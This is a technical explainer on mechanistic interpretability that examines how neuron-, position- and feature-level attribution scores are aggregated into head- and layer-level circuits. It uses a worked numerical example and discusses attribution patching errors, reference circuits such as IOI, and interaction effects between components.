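# Converting neuron, position and feature attributions into head-level and layer-level circuits

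## What does it mean to score a fine-grained result against a coarse circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the parts of a neural network compute its outputs. One of its main products is the circuit, a small set of a model's parts and the connections between them that is responsible for a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers found the early circuits largely by hand. Automated methods now do much of this work, typically by giving every part a number that estimates its importance and keeping the parts with the largest numbers.

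Those parts come in very different sizes. A method may score single neurons, of which a language model has hundreds of thousands or more, while the circuit treated as correct consists of whole attention heads, of which there may be a few hundred. Checking whether the method found the right circuit requires first combining the scores of many small parts into one result for each large part. Several rules for doing this are in use, and they can give different results.

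### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Each token position keeps one running vector, which is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. All computation happens in the components, which take their input from the stream through a linear map and add their output back to it.

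The model computes with two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An attention head carries information between positions. It forms a weighted mixture of the stream's vectors at the current and earlier positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A layer contains several heads, which software usually computes as one block. Elhage and colleagues show that the block's output equals a sum of separate outputs, one per head, so each head can be treated as a separate component. An MLP works at one position at a time. It maps the stream's vector to a hidden layer, typically four times as wide, applies a non-linear function, and maps the result back to the original width.

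Since every output stays in the sum, a head in the second layer can affect a head in the tenth directly as well as through the layers between. The model is therefore a graph whose nodes are its components, with an edge wherever one component's output reaches another's input. A circuit is a subgraph. The coarse nodes are attention heads, MLPs and whole layers.

A coarse node can be divided into finer units by neuron, by token position, or by both. A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector, which holds the numbers a component computes on a given input. Much of the literature reserves the word for the hidden units of an MLP, but *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses it for any single dimension of a hidden vector, whether or not a non-linear function precedes it. The broader definition is more useful here because it gives attention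 heads neurons too, often 64 or 128 per head. A component can also be divided by token position, since a head computes a separate output at each position of the prompt. Dividing by both gives a smaller unit, one neuron at one position.

Learned features do not follow the model's own coordinates. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe an activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. In the notation of *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), the autoencoder turns a vector $h$ of $d$ neuron activations into a much longer vector $z$ of $D$ feature activations, and then reconstructs the original:

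$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, and the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are learned. Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ plus a penalty that favours a sparse $z$, with most entries at zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in activation space.

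The choice of unit greatly changes the size of the problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits at two resolutions from five models of roughly two to four billion parameters. The models had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs in total, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Splitting by position multiplies the number again. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) put the number of neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, at 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt.

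Resolution also changes what one finds. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani kept the top-scoring 10% of parts, then formed a task circuit from the parts that recurred on at least half of the prompts. With heads and MLPs as the parts, and with the more common of their two scoring methods, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single prompt. With neurons it covered 3.9%. Random picks of 10% would have left the task circuit practically empty at both resolutions, so chance overlap does not explain the gap. It may be that the same MLP recurs on every prompt while different neurons inside it contribute. The neuron circuits were, however, more specific to their tasks. Switching off a task's own neurons damaged that task far more than switching off another task's neurons, whereas with heads and MLPs the damage was similar in both cases. A neuron circuit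 and a head circuit for the same behaviour can therefore be rather different even when one method produces both, and converting between them will probably lose information.

### Activation patching and its linear estimate

The most direct way to find out whether part of a model matters is to interfere with it. Activation patching does this with two prompts that differ in one detail. In a standard example from Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the right answer to the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" is "Mary", and changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the right answer "John". The metric is the difference between the model's logits (its raw scores for possible next tokens) for the two names. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single activation with its value from the other prompt, recomputes the later layers, and measures how much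 the metric changes.

The exchange can go in either direction. Nanda inserts activations from the clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, into the run on the corrupted prompt to test whether an activation is enough to restore the answer. Kramár and colleagues insert activations from the corrupted prompt into the clean run to see which replacements disrupt the behaviour. Changing the direction usually flips the sign of the effect, so the sign is hard to interpret without knowing which direction was used.

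Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a compact statement. Let $a$ be a unit's activation in the ordinary run, $a' = a + \delta$ its value on the contrasting prompt, and $M$ the metric as a function of that activation, with everything else fixed. The exact effect of the patch is

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a).$$

Measuring it takes a separate run of the model for every unit, which is hopeless for billions of them. Attribution patching replaces $M$ by its linear approximation at $a$:

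$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta = \sum_i \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\,\delta_i.$$

The estimate is the change in activation times the gradient, summed over coordinates. If a neuron's activation changes by 2, and the metric rises by 1.5 for each unit increase in that activation, the neuron's attribution score is 3. Two forward runs give all the changes and one backward run gives all the gradients, so the number of runs does not grow with the number of units. Nanda estimated a speed-up of about 30,000 times for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers.

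That formula adds up the neurons' scores to get the head's score at that position. Nanda points out that scores also add up across the neurons of an MLP, the heads of a layer and the positions of a component, but not across layers, because some of an early head's effect passes through later heads. Scores add up in these cases because the estimate is linear. Exact effects may not add up, because units that change together can interact. The second-order expansion that Zhang and Wang use includes a cross term for this interaction, and measuring the units one at a time misses it.

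The estimate can also be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with exact effects for edges and found a weak relation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates about twice the true size on the fitted line. Kramár and colleagues identified two cases in which the estimate misses important components. In the first, the gradient is close to zero on a flat stretch of a non-linear function, although a full replacement would have a large effect. In the second, a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, so a small error in either can bring the estimated total to zero. A common remedy for flat stretches is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts; Li and Subramani used five.

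Zhang and Wang trace the dominant error to the response of the network downstream of the patch. Its leading term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\mathsf{T}}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The patched component's own curvature was almost uncorrelated with the error (0.04 across three model families). The error may be concentrated in very few components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the test error on GPT-2. An aggregation rule, which turns fine scores into a score or verdict for a coarse node, cannot repair these errors because it has only the fine scores to work from. How much a few bad scores can distort the coarse result depends on the rule.

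### Precision, recall and AUROC

Grading a method requires a reference circuit, a set of components or edges that counts as the correct answer. One widely used reference circuit is the set of 26 attention heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified in GPT-2 small for the John-and-Mary task, known as indirect object identification (IOI).

Suppose a method ranks a model's six components by score, and the two that belong to the reference circuit come first and third. Precision is the share of selected components that belong to the reference circuit, and recall is the share of the reference circuit that the method selected. Keeping the top three components gives a precision of 2/3, because two of the three are correct, and a recall of 1, because both reference components are included. With the same ranking, keeping only the top component raises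 precision to 1 and lowers recall to 1/2.

AUROC avoids the need for a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen item inside the reference circuit scores above a randomly chosen item outside it, with ties counting half. The example has two components inside the circuit and four outside, which gives eight pairs. The first-ranked component scores above all four outside the circuit and the third-ranked one scores above three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random scores get 0.5 on average.

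The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) draws this curve by treating discovery as a yes-or-no classification of edges. It plots the true-positive rate (recall) against the false-positive rate, the share of edges outside the circuit that are wrongly selected, as the cut-off varies. In the six-component example, selecting the top three components gives a false-positive rate of 1/4, and the area under the full curve is again 0.875.

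Precision, recall and AUROC all require a known reference circuit. Nobody knows the true circuit in a realistic model, so Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a known circuit for the IOI task and reported AUROC only for that model. For ordinary models they rely on faithfulness, which needs no reference circuit. It measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated (its activations are replaced, for instance by their values on the contrasting prompt). The other three measures also require the method's output and the reference to consist of the same kind of item, so a neuron cannot be scored as a hit or a miss against a list of heads.

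### Three decisions in every conversion

Scoring a coarse circuit from fine-grained results requires a rule for combining the scores. Li and Subramani compute a head's score by summing signed scores over token positions and the head's dimensions. The core of this calculation is one line of code, so it is easy to overlook. *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores a unit by summing the absolute scores of the edges that touch it. Scores also have to be combined across prompts. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate on each pair of prompts before averaging, so that a unit which raises the metric on one pair and lowers it on another does not score near zero. This removes the signs, so they are unavailable if the scores are later summed.

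A method also needs a cut-off, which may be a fixed threshold or a fixed percentage of the parts. The same percentage keeps very different numbers of parts at different resolutions. In the models of Li and Subramani, the top 10% is between 23 and 119 heads and MLPs, or between 23,000 and 35,000 neurons. A method can apply the cut-off after combining neuron scores into head scores, which gives a list of heads directly. If it selects neurons first, it needs another rule for when a head counts as selected, which may require one selected neuron, a certain number, or a certain share.

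Ownership, the assignment of each fine unit to a coarse node, is often straightforward. For example, a coordinate of a head's output belongs to that head. MLPs are less simple. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library in which "MLP neuron" can have two meanings. By default, it is one dimension of the residual stream, at the point where the MLP takes its input and adds its output. With another setting, it is one hidden unit inside the MLP, and there are typically four times as many hidden units as residual stream dimensions. Both kinds of neuron belong to the same MLP, but their scores differ in number and meaning.

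A unit may also not belong to any single component. A coordinate of the residual stream after ten layers is a sum of contributions from every earlier component, and an autoencoder trained at that point learns its features from these sums. The model's architecture doesn't determine which head or MLP such a unit should be assigned to, so an analyst who assigns it to one has to choose. Token positions raise a smaller version of this problem, because some computation graphs have one node per head for the whole prompt, while others, as Conmy and colleagues note, have a separate node for each position.

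### A running example

A small example with invented numbers lets us compare the rules on the same data. The model has four attention heads, A, B, C and D, and one MLP, M. The reference circuit consists of heads A and B. Each head has two neurons, and the prompt has two token positions, so each head has four fine units. M has twenty. Each unit's attribution score is the estimated change in the metric when only that unit takes its value from the contrasting prompt.

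| Coarse node | In the reference circuit? | Fine units | Attribution scores (for heads: position 1, position 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | yes | 4 | neuron 1: +5, −4; neuron 2: +0.5, −0.5 |
| Head B | yes | 4 | neuron 1: +3, +3; neuron 2: +1, +1 |
| Head C | no | 4 | neuron 1: +1, +1; neuron 2: +1, +1 |
| Head D | no | 4 | neuron 1: +3.5, 0; neuron 2: −3.5, 0 |
| MLP M | no | 20 | alternating +0.6 and −0.6, ten of each |

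Head A has the strongest single unit in the model, but the same neuron moves the metric in the opposite direction at the next position. Head B is steady, with every score positive and most of its strength in one neuron. Head C is also steady, but weak throughout. In head D, two neurons have opposite effects at the first position, and no neuron has an effect at the second. M has no strong unit, only many weak ones with mixed signs.

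## At what resolution is the reference circuit itself defined?

The reference circuit in the running example is a list of two heads, A and B. Published circuits are rarely this simple. Researchers describe a circuit at whatever resolution suited their experiments, and benchmark builders often have to convert it to another resolution before scoring methods against it.

### From heads at particular tokens to a list of edges

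Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small as the IOI circuit and specified the token at which each group of heads acts. In the John-and-Mary prompt, which ends with "John gave the bag to", the duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name is repeated. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) act at the final "to", where they retrieve this information from the second "John" and steer the name mover heads away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy the other name into the prediction, also at "to". The circuit also includes negative name movers, which push the prediction away from the right answer, and backup name movers, which take over when the ordinary ones fail.

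Conmy and colleagues rewrote this account as a list of edges because their method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), returns edges and has to be compared with a reference made of edges. ACDC works backwards from the output and deletes every edge whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. Wherever Wang and colleagues had drawn a link between two groups of heads, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the other. They also added all connections between these heads and the MLPs, the input and the output. The resulting reference has 1,041 of the 32,923 edges in the whole graph.

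Under this rule, a link between a group of four heads and a group of three becomes twelve edges, even if some of them don't matter. The graph also omits token positions, because each edge joins two heads for the whole prompt. A method therefore gets full credit for picking the right head even if it did so because of the head's activity at an irrelevant token.

Conmy and colleagues warn that such references probably include superfluous edges and lack more important ones, which limits what one can conclude from the scores. When they ran GPT-2 small with only the 1,041 edges intact, the logit difference between the two names was 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, so the list captures most of the behaviour. This test is better at detecting missing edges than superfluous ones, because an extra edge often does no harm.

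Their reference circuit for another task, Greater-Than, was a more deliberate compromise. The model has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien's published circuit included all connections from earlier in the model into the queries of certain middle-layer heads (a head's query helps determine which positions it attends to). These connections would have made up more than half of the edge list, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLPs. The final list has 262 edges. If a method selects one of the omitted connections, it counts as a false positive even though the original circuit contains it.

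Heimersheim and Janiak studied the docstring circuit in a small attention-only model that completes the documentation of Python functions. They looked at each head's output at each token separately and found that head 4 in layer 1 does different jobs at two different tokens. Conmy and colleagues did not separate positions, because doing so with the long prompts would have made their experiments much slower, so their graph has a single node for both jobs. They point out that nobody could recover the distinction from ACDC's output alone.

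The docstring case also shows that a more detailed reference can be a worse one. Heimersheim and Janiak had tested eight heads with all the connections between them (464 edges). They had also proposed which connections mattered most, but lacked the software to test this. Conmy and colleagues built the proposed circuit, which has 37 edges, and used it as the reference. The average logit difference in favor of the right answer is 0.48 for the full model, −0.62 for the eight heads and −1.6 for the 37 edges, so the reference circuit on average gives a wrong answer a higher logit than the right one.

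One ACDC run found a 98-edge circuit with a logit difference of 0.32. This circuit's output distribution was also closer to the full model's than the reference circuit's was. But the reference has only 37 edges, so at least 61 of the 98 count as mistakes, and precision cannot exceed 38%.

### Circuits known by construction

Researchers who build a model around a chosen circuit don't have to discover the reference circuit. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes Tracr, which compiles programs into standard transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language for computations that a transformer can carry out, and the compiled model implements the program by construction.

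Conmy and colleagues used two models compiled with Tracr. One reports, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", and the other reverses a list. The reference circuits have 10 and 15 edges and do not divide the residual stream into dimensions. They also ran ACDC on individual neurons, and for the first program it returned only neurons that the compiled model uses. They note that this result is finer than the reference they use elsewhere. Their published AUROC values for Tracr therefore measure recovery at the coarser resolution, although the compiled program also determines which neurons are correct.

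An exact reference alone does not make scores comparable. ACDC had an AUROC of 1 on both programs when it replaced activations with zeros, but 0.679 and 0.200 (well below chance) when it used activations from a contrasting input. The reference was the same each time, so the difference came entirely from the ablation method.

Compiled transformers are also rather unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their features don't share dimensions, whereas features in trained models often do. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 small transformers to implement known circuits. The circuits for 85 of them come from Tracr programs, and the last implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

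The training relies on interchange interventions, which are activation patches between two inputs. Let $P$ be the known program, $T$ the transformer in training, and $V$ a step of the program. Before training starts, the researchers assign each step to a component of the transformer, $\Pi(V)$. They then run both $P$ and $T$ on an input $b$ while replacing the value of $V$, or of its assigned component, with the value it would have on another input $s$. The first part of the training loss penalises any difference between the two outputs:

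$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{Int}(P, b, s, V),\ \text{Int}(T, b, s, \Pi(V))\big).$$

This loss alone leaves a gap, because it never touches the components that have no assigned step. Such a component can learn to influence the output while every assigned component passes its test. Gupta and colleagues close the gap with a strictness loss. They pick an unassigned component $U$, replace its value in the same way, and penalise any departure from the correct output $y_b$:

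$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{Int}(T, b, s, U)\big).$$

A third term rewards correct answers when there is no intervention. The 16 program-based models in the main evaluation were trained until they passed both kinds of intervention on every validation example. For 69 later models, the strictness loss instead replaces a random half of the unassigned components at once, because otherwise one unassigned component could stay inactive until another failed and then take over its function.

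Despite this guarantee, an unassigned component may still add a constant to the output. Swapping one input for another leaves the constant unchanged, but setting the component to zero removes it. In one model, which computes the difference between two running fractions, at least half of the unassigned components changed 75% or more of the outputs when Gupta and colleagues set them to zero. The same components changed practically none under the interchange interventions used in training. Gupta and colleagues read this as a possible sign that the circuits are not entirely true, but note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

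The guarantee also applies only to whole components. In the program-based models, the assigned units are whole heads and whole MLPs, and every intervention replaces a whole unit, so the loss does not determine which neurons inside a head carry the program's variable, or at which tokens. In the running example, if the +3.5 and −3.5 of head D's two neurons add up to zero, replacing the whole head changes nothing, and head D passes the strictness test as an unassigned component. A method that scores neurons would still rank those two among the strongest units in the model. There is no evidence that InterpBench models often contain such pairs, but the training does not rule them out.

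Gupta and colleagues faced a version of this problem. The methods they compared assign separate nodes to a head's query, its key (which the query is matched against) and its value (which determines what the head carries), but the training doesn't constrain how a head divides its work among these parts. They therefore counted a head as selected if a method had selected any of its parts, and converted the reference in the same way before scoring. This any-member rule makes the comparison consistent with what the training guarantees. They suggest training models at finer resolutions, such as subspaces within a head, as future work.

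Their IOI model has an even coarser reference. The model has six layers of four heads each, and each step of the simplified circuit corresponds to an entire layer, so the construction doesn't determine which of a layer's four heads should count as correct. Anyone scoring single heads on this model must either count all four or choose among them. The published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, by contrast, lists individual heads.

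### Telling an error in the reference from an error in the conversion

When a method selects a head that is not on the reference list, the original researchers may have missed a head that matters, or the rule that converts neuron scores into a head-level selection may have included the head without good reason. Precision falls by the same amount in both cases.

Gupta and colleagues replaced one component of GPT-2 small at a time on 10,000 IOI prompts and recorded how often the model's answer changed. The median was 1.4% of prompts for components in the reference IOI circuit and 0.8% for components outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. In their own IOI model, the median was 99% for components inside the circuit and zero for those outside.

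The list could still be right despite the small effects in GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the real circuit may be more spread out or contain redundant parts. Backup name movers belong on the list, but they should have little effect while the ordinary name movers are working. A method that patches one component at a time will tend to rank such heads low, and aggregating their neuron scores better won't change that.

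Gupta and colleagues left the first-layer MLP out of this comparison, although replacing it changed the answer on 99.9% of prompts. They explain that Wang and colleagues did not study it and that the ACDC reference does not label it as part of the circuit. But Conmy and colleagues state in their appendix that their reference includes all connections between the MLPs and the circuit's heads. The two descriptions seem to conflict about whether this MLP is included. Wang and colleagues listed only heads, so anyone who extends their list to a graph with MLPs has to supply a label that the original experiments did not establish.

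MLPs are also where attribution methods disagree most. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking of components instead of estimating each effect separately. Each training step draws a random budget $k$. Roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components mostly keep their activations, while the rest move towards their values on the contrasting input. The training step then adjusts the scores so that the model better preserves its original answer. Because the budget varies, the same scores have to work for both small and large circuits.

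Arora and colleagues compared this learned ranking with those of other methods on the MIB tasks, which include IOI in GPT-2 small. The learned ranking differed clearly from those of the weaker gradient methods on MLPs, but not on attention heads. It was close to the rankings from exact patching and the stronger gradient methods. For arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, the method also gave high ranks to two heads identified in earlier work, head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16.

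These comparisons average over tasks, so the methods could still disagree sharply about a particular IOI head. Still, the comparisons suggest that the published IOI circuit is poor for choosing between methods. It is most specific about heads, on which the methods largely agree, and the MLP labels came mainly from the conversion.

When a method and the reference disagree about a single head, an exact patch of the whole head can often show why. For example, a neuron-level method might select head D because it scores +3.5, while the reference omits it. If patching all of D at every position leaves the metric unchanged, the reference was probably right, and the aggregation rule selected a head whose parts offset each other. If the metric changes a lot, the reference probably missed a head. If the effect is small and the model may contain backups, the patch has to be repeated with the suspected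 backups disabled.

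## What happens when fine scores are added up?

The most obvious way to score a coarse node is to add up the scores of its fine units. In a signed sum, positive and negative scores can cancel, and nodes are ranked by the magnitude of the total. An absolute sum ignores the signs. Dividing the absolute sum by the number of fine units gives the mean absolute score, which removes the advantage of having more units.

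In the running example, these rules rank the nodes differently, although they start from the same 36 scores:

| Coarse node | In the reference circuit? | Fine units | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | yes | 4 | +1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Head B | yes | 4 | +8 | 8 | 2 |
| Head C | no | 4 | +4 | 4 | 1 |
| Head D | no | 4 | 0 | 7 | 1.75 |
| MLP M | no | 20 | 0 | 12 | 0.6 |

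If an analyst keeps the top two nodes, the signed sum selects B and C, the absolute sum selects M and A, and the mean selects A and B. Only the mean recovers the reference circuit. The signed and absolute sums both have a precision and recall of 1/2, but the signed sum has a higher AUROC (0.83 versus 0.67) because its only ranking error is placing C above A, whereas the absolute sum places M above both A and B.

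The absolute sum and the mean rank the four heads in the same order. Their overall rankings differ only because M has twenty units, while each head has four. Heads in a real model usually have the same width, so dividing by the number of units makes little difference unless heads are compared with MLPs.

### Signed scores add up exactly

With attribution patching, a head's own score and the signed sum of its neurons' scores are the same inner product. If $\delta$ is the change in the head's activation vector $z$ at one token position, and $g$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to $z$, then

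$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{head}} = g^{\mathsf{T}}\delta = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i = \sum_i s_i,$$

where $s_i = g_i\delta_i$ is the attribution score of neuron $i$. Adding positions only makes the two vectors longer.

The total also does not depend on the coordinates that describe the activation. Take any invertible matrix $R$ and describe the head by $\tilde{z} = Rz$ instead of $z$. The change becomes $R\delta$ and the gradient becomes $R^{-\mathsf{T}}g$, so

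$$(R^{-\mathsf{T}}g)^{\mathsf{T}}(R\delta) = g^{\mathsf{T}}R^{-1}R\,\delta = g^{\mathsf{T}}\delta.$$

The individual scores can change completely while their sum stays the same.

A similar argument covers the head's output matrix $W$, which maps the head's activation to the vector $o = Wz$ that it adds to the residual stream. The change in $o$ is $W\delta$. By the chain rule, the gradients before and after the matrix satisfy $g = W^{\mathsf{T}}g_o$. Hence

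$$g_o^{\mathsf{T}}(W\delta) = (W^{\mathsf{T}}g_o)^{\mathsf{T}}\delta = g^{\mathsf{T}}\delta.$$

In GPT-2 small, a head has 64 coordinates before its output matrix and 768 after it, and both sets of scores add up to the same total.

Software can read a head's neurons before or after the output matrix, and the description doesn't always make clear which was used. Seth and colleagues describe an attention neuron as a single channel of the head's dimension, and Llama-3.2-1B has 64 of these per head. But they count 1,179,648 neurons in that model's 512 heads and 16 MLPs, which fits 2,048 neurons per head, the width after the output matrix, plus 8,192 per MLP. The discrepancy doesn't matter for signed sums of attribution-patching scores, but it matters a lot for absolute sums and means.

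The equality survives integrated gradients, because the score is still one inner product, now with an averaged gradient. In one case it becomes stronger. If the averaging points lie on the straight line between the head's two activations, and nothing else in the model is patched along the way, then

$$\int_0^1 \nabla_z M(z + \alpha\delta)^{\mathsf{T}}\delta\; d\alpha = M(z+\delta) - M(z).$$

The right-hand side is the exact effect of patching the whole head. With enough points, the signed sum of the neurons' scores approaches this effect, including any interactions between the neurons. Another variant, which needs fewer runs, moves the model's input embeddings from one prompt to the other and averages the gradients at each component along the way. Its scores still add up across neurons, but the total for a single head may not match the exact effect. According to Mueller and colleagues, the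 number of runs for this variant grows only with the number of points, while for the variant that moves activations it grows with the number of points times the number of layers.

All of this requires keeping each score's sign until the scores are added. Suppose a head's two neurons score +3 and −1 on one pair of prompts, and −1 and +3 on another. The head scores 2 on both pairs, so its average is 2. If the analyst first averages each neuron's absolute score across the pairs, each neuron gets 2 and the head gets 4.

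AtP\*, the improved method of Kramár and colleagues, makes it easy to take absolute values before adding scores. One of its additions, GradDrop, runs one backward pass per layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It does this to find units whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers. Two of the neurons it recovered had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. To get a head's score from GradDrop, one has to add the neurons' signed scores within each backward pass before taking absolute values.

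### Absolute sums depend on the coordinates

Head D shows that an absolute sum can change with the coordinates used to describe an activation. Suppose both of its neurons change by 1 at the first position, and their gradients are +3.5 and −3.5. The same activation can also be described by the sum and difference of the two neurons, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$ so that the change of coordinates is a rotation. The sum coordinate changes by $\sqrt{2}$ but has a gradient of zero. The difference coordinate has a gradient of about 4.95 but does not change. Both scores are therefore zero, so D's absolute sum falls from 7 to 0. Its signed sum is zero in either description.

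In general, rotating the coordinates at one position can give the absolute sum any value from $|g^{\mathsf{T}}\delta|$ to $\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$. Pointing one axis along $\delta$ gives the lower end, which is the size of the signed sum. The upper end is the product of the two vectors' lengths, and Head D happened to start there.

For attention heads, this dependence on the choice of coordinates is a weakness, because the model gives no reason to prefer one set over another. No non-linear function separates the matrix that produces a head's value vectors from the output matrix, so one can rotate the value vectors and reverse the rotation in the output matrix without changing the model's behaviour on any prompt. Two models with identical outputs, whose heads do the same things, can therefore have different absolute sums for the same head. The mean absolute score has the same problem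 and also depends on the number of coordinates. For a GPT-2 small head, the absolute sum is divided by 64 if the head is read before its output matrix and by 768 if it is read after.

The hidden neurons of an MLP are different because a non-linear function acts on each of them separately, so rotating them would usually change what the MLP computes. An absolute sum over these neurons at least uses the model's own coordinates. This advantage largely disappears if one scores an MLP by residual-stream dimensions, the default in Seth and colleagues' library, because the surrounding weight matrices can absorb most of the effect of rotating the stream.

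The absolute sum is still useful because a signed sum near zero can mean either that nothing happens inside a node or that two strong effects cancel. Whether the second case should count as a hit depends on how researchers obtained the reference circuit. If they patched whole heads, as in the training of the InterpBench models, a head whose parts cancel belongs outside the circuit, and the signed sum is the natural choice. If they studied what a head does at particular tokens, a head like A may belong inside, even though its strong scores of +5 and −4 nearly cancel. Cancellation between token positions is a separate problem, which *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured directly.

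### Exact effects need not add up

The equality holds only for the linear estimates. When neurons interact, the exact effect of patching a whole head can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

Suppose a later part of the model computes $\max(0, x + y - 1)$ from two neurons that are both 0 on the ordinary prompt and 1 on the contrasting one. Patching either neuron alone changes nothing, but patching both raises the result by 1. If the later part computes $\min(1, x + y)$ instead, patching either neuron or both raises the result by 1. The joint effect is larger than the sum of the single effects in the first case and smaller in the second.

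Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give a general formula for the difference. Write $\Delta_S$ for the exact effect of intervening on a set of units $S$. The interaction of two units is what remains after subtracting their separate effects:

$$I_{\{1,2\}} = \Delta_{\{1,2\}} - \Delta_{\{1\}} - \Delta_{\{2\}}.$$

Larger groups have interactions of their own, defined by subtracting everything that smaller groups already account for. The joint effect is then the sum over all non-empty subsets,

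$$\Delta_S = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I_T.$$

Adding single-unit effects leaves out the terms for subsets with more than one unit. A head with 64 neurons has $2^{64} - 1$ non-empty subsets, too many to measure one by one. Patching the whole head gives the sum of the terms for all subsets in a single run.

A signed sum of attribution scores can differ from the exact effect of a head because each neuron's estimate may be wrong and because the neurons may interact. Better estimates for single neurons reduce only the first error. Kramár and colleagues report Nanda's related suspicion that attribution patching may work worse for large components, because a larger change is more likely to have non-linear effects.

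They also tested search methods for finding important units that assume effects are approximately additive. One method patches many random subsets and compares the average effect when a given unit is in the subset with the average when it isn't. This gives an unbiased estimate of the unit's effect if there are no interactions. Another patches fixed blocks of units and looks inside the blocks with the largest effects first. This search would reach a block late if its units' effects cancel out, even if each unit has a strong effect.

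### Measurements of joint and summed effects

Adding up the effects of restoring single layers can underestimate the effect of restoring them together. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted the subject, and restored the outputs of three, five or ten neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token. The peak joint effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times, respectively, the peak sums of the effects of restoring each layer separately.

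The experiments behind these ratios measured the probability of the right answer. Probability is a non-linear function of the logits, so some of the excess may come from the metric. But Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across different metrics, window sizes and ways of corrupting the prompt. They suggest that restoring several layers together may block corrupted information that would otherwise flow through the window, or that the layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone.

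Backup heads can produce an even larger gap. Gong and colleagues removed the three main name mover heads from GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The logit difference between the right and the wrong name, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. When the researchers also removed the backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

Measurements on the intact model are poor at finding these backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing them one at a time gave an AUROC of 0.603 for the eight backups, and the best attribution method on the intact model reached 0.665. Gong and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.941 by ranking each head by how much its effect grew after they removed the name movers. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can have exactly the same single-unit measurements as an irrelevant component, in which case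 those measurements cannot distinguish the two.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports a similar result for pairs. Among ten heads of the IOI circuit, three had almost no effect when patched alone but contributed in combination with others. Two of these three, head 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10, are name movers, so even an accurate single-head score could miss them.

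The joint effect of several components can also be much smaller than the sum of their separate effects. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. Setting two of its first-layer heads to zero together reduced the logit difference by 0.732, whereas the separate reductions added up to 2.244. The numbers for a pair in the next layer were 0.738 and 2.236. The effects were roughly additive when one head came from each pair.

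Removing both heads together did less than half as much damage (0.732) as the total from removing each one separately (2.244), so removing at least one of them alone did more damage than removing both. The paper calls this pattern redundancy, but it can't be the usual kind, in which removing one head should do little damage because the other takes over. Each head's output may be misleading without the other's, although we can't confirm this from the totals alone.

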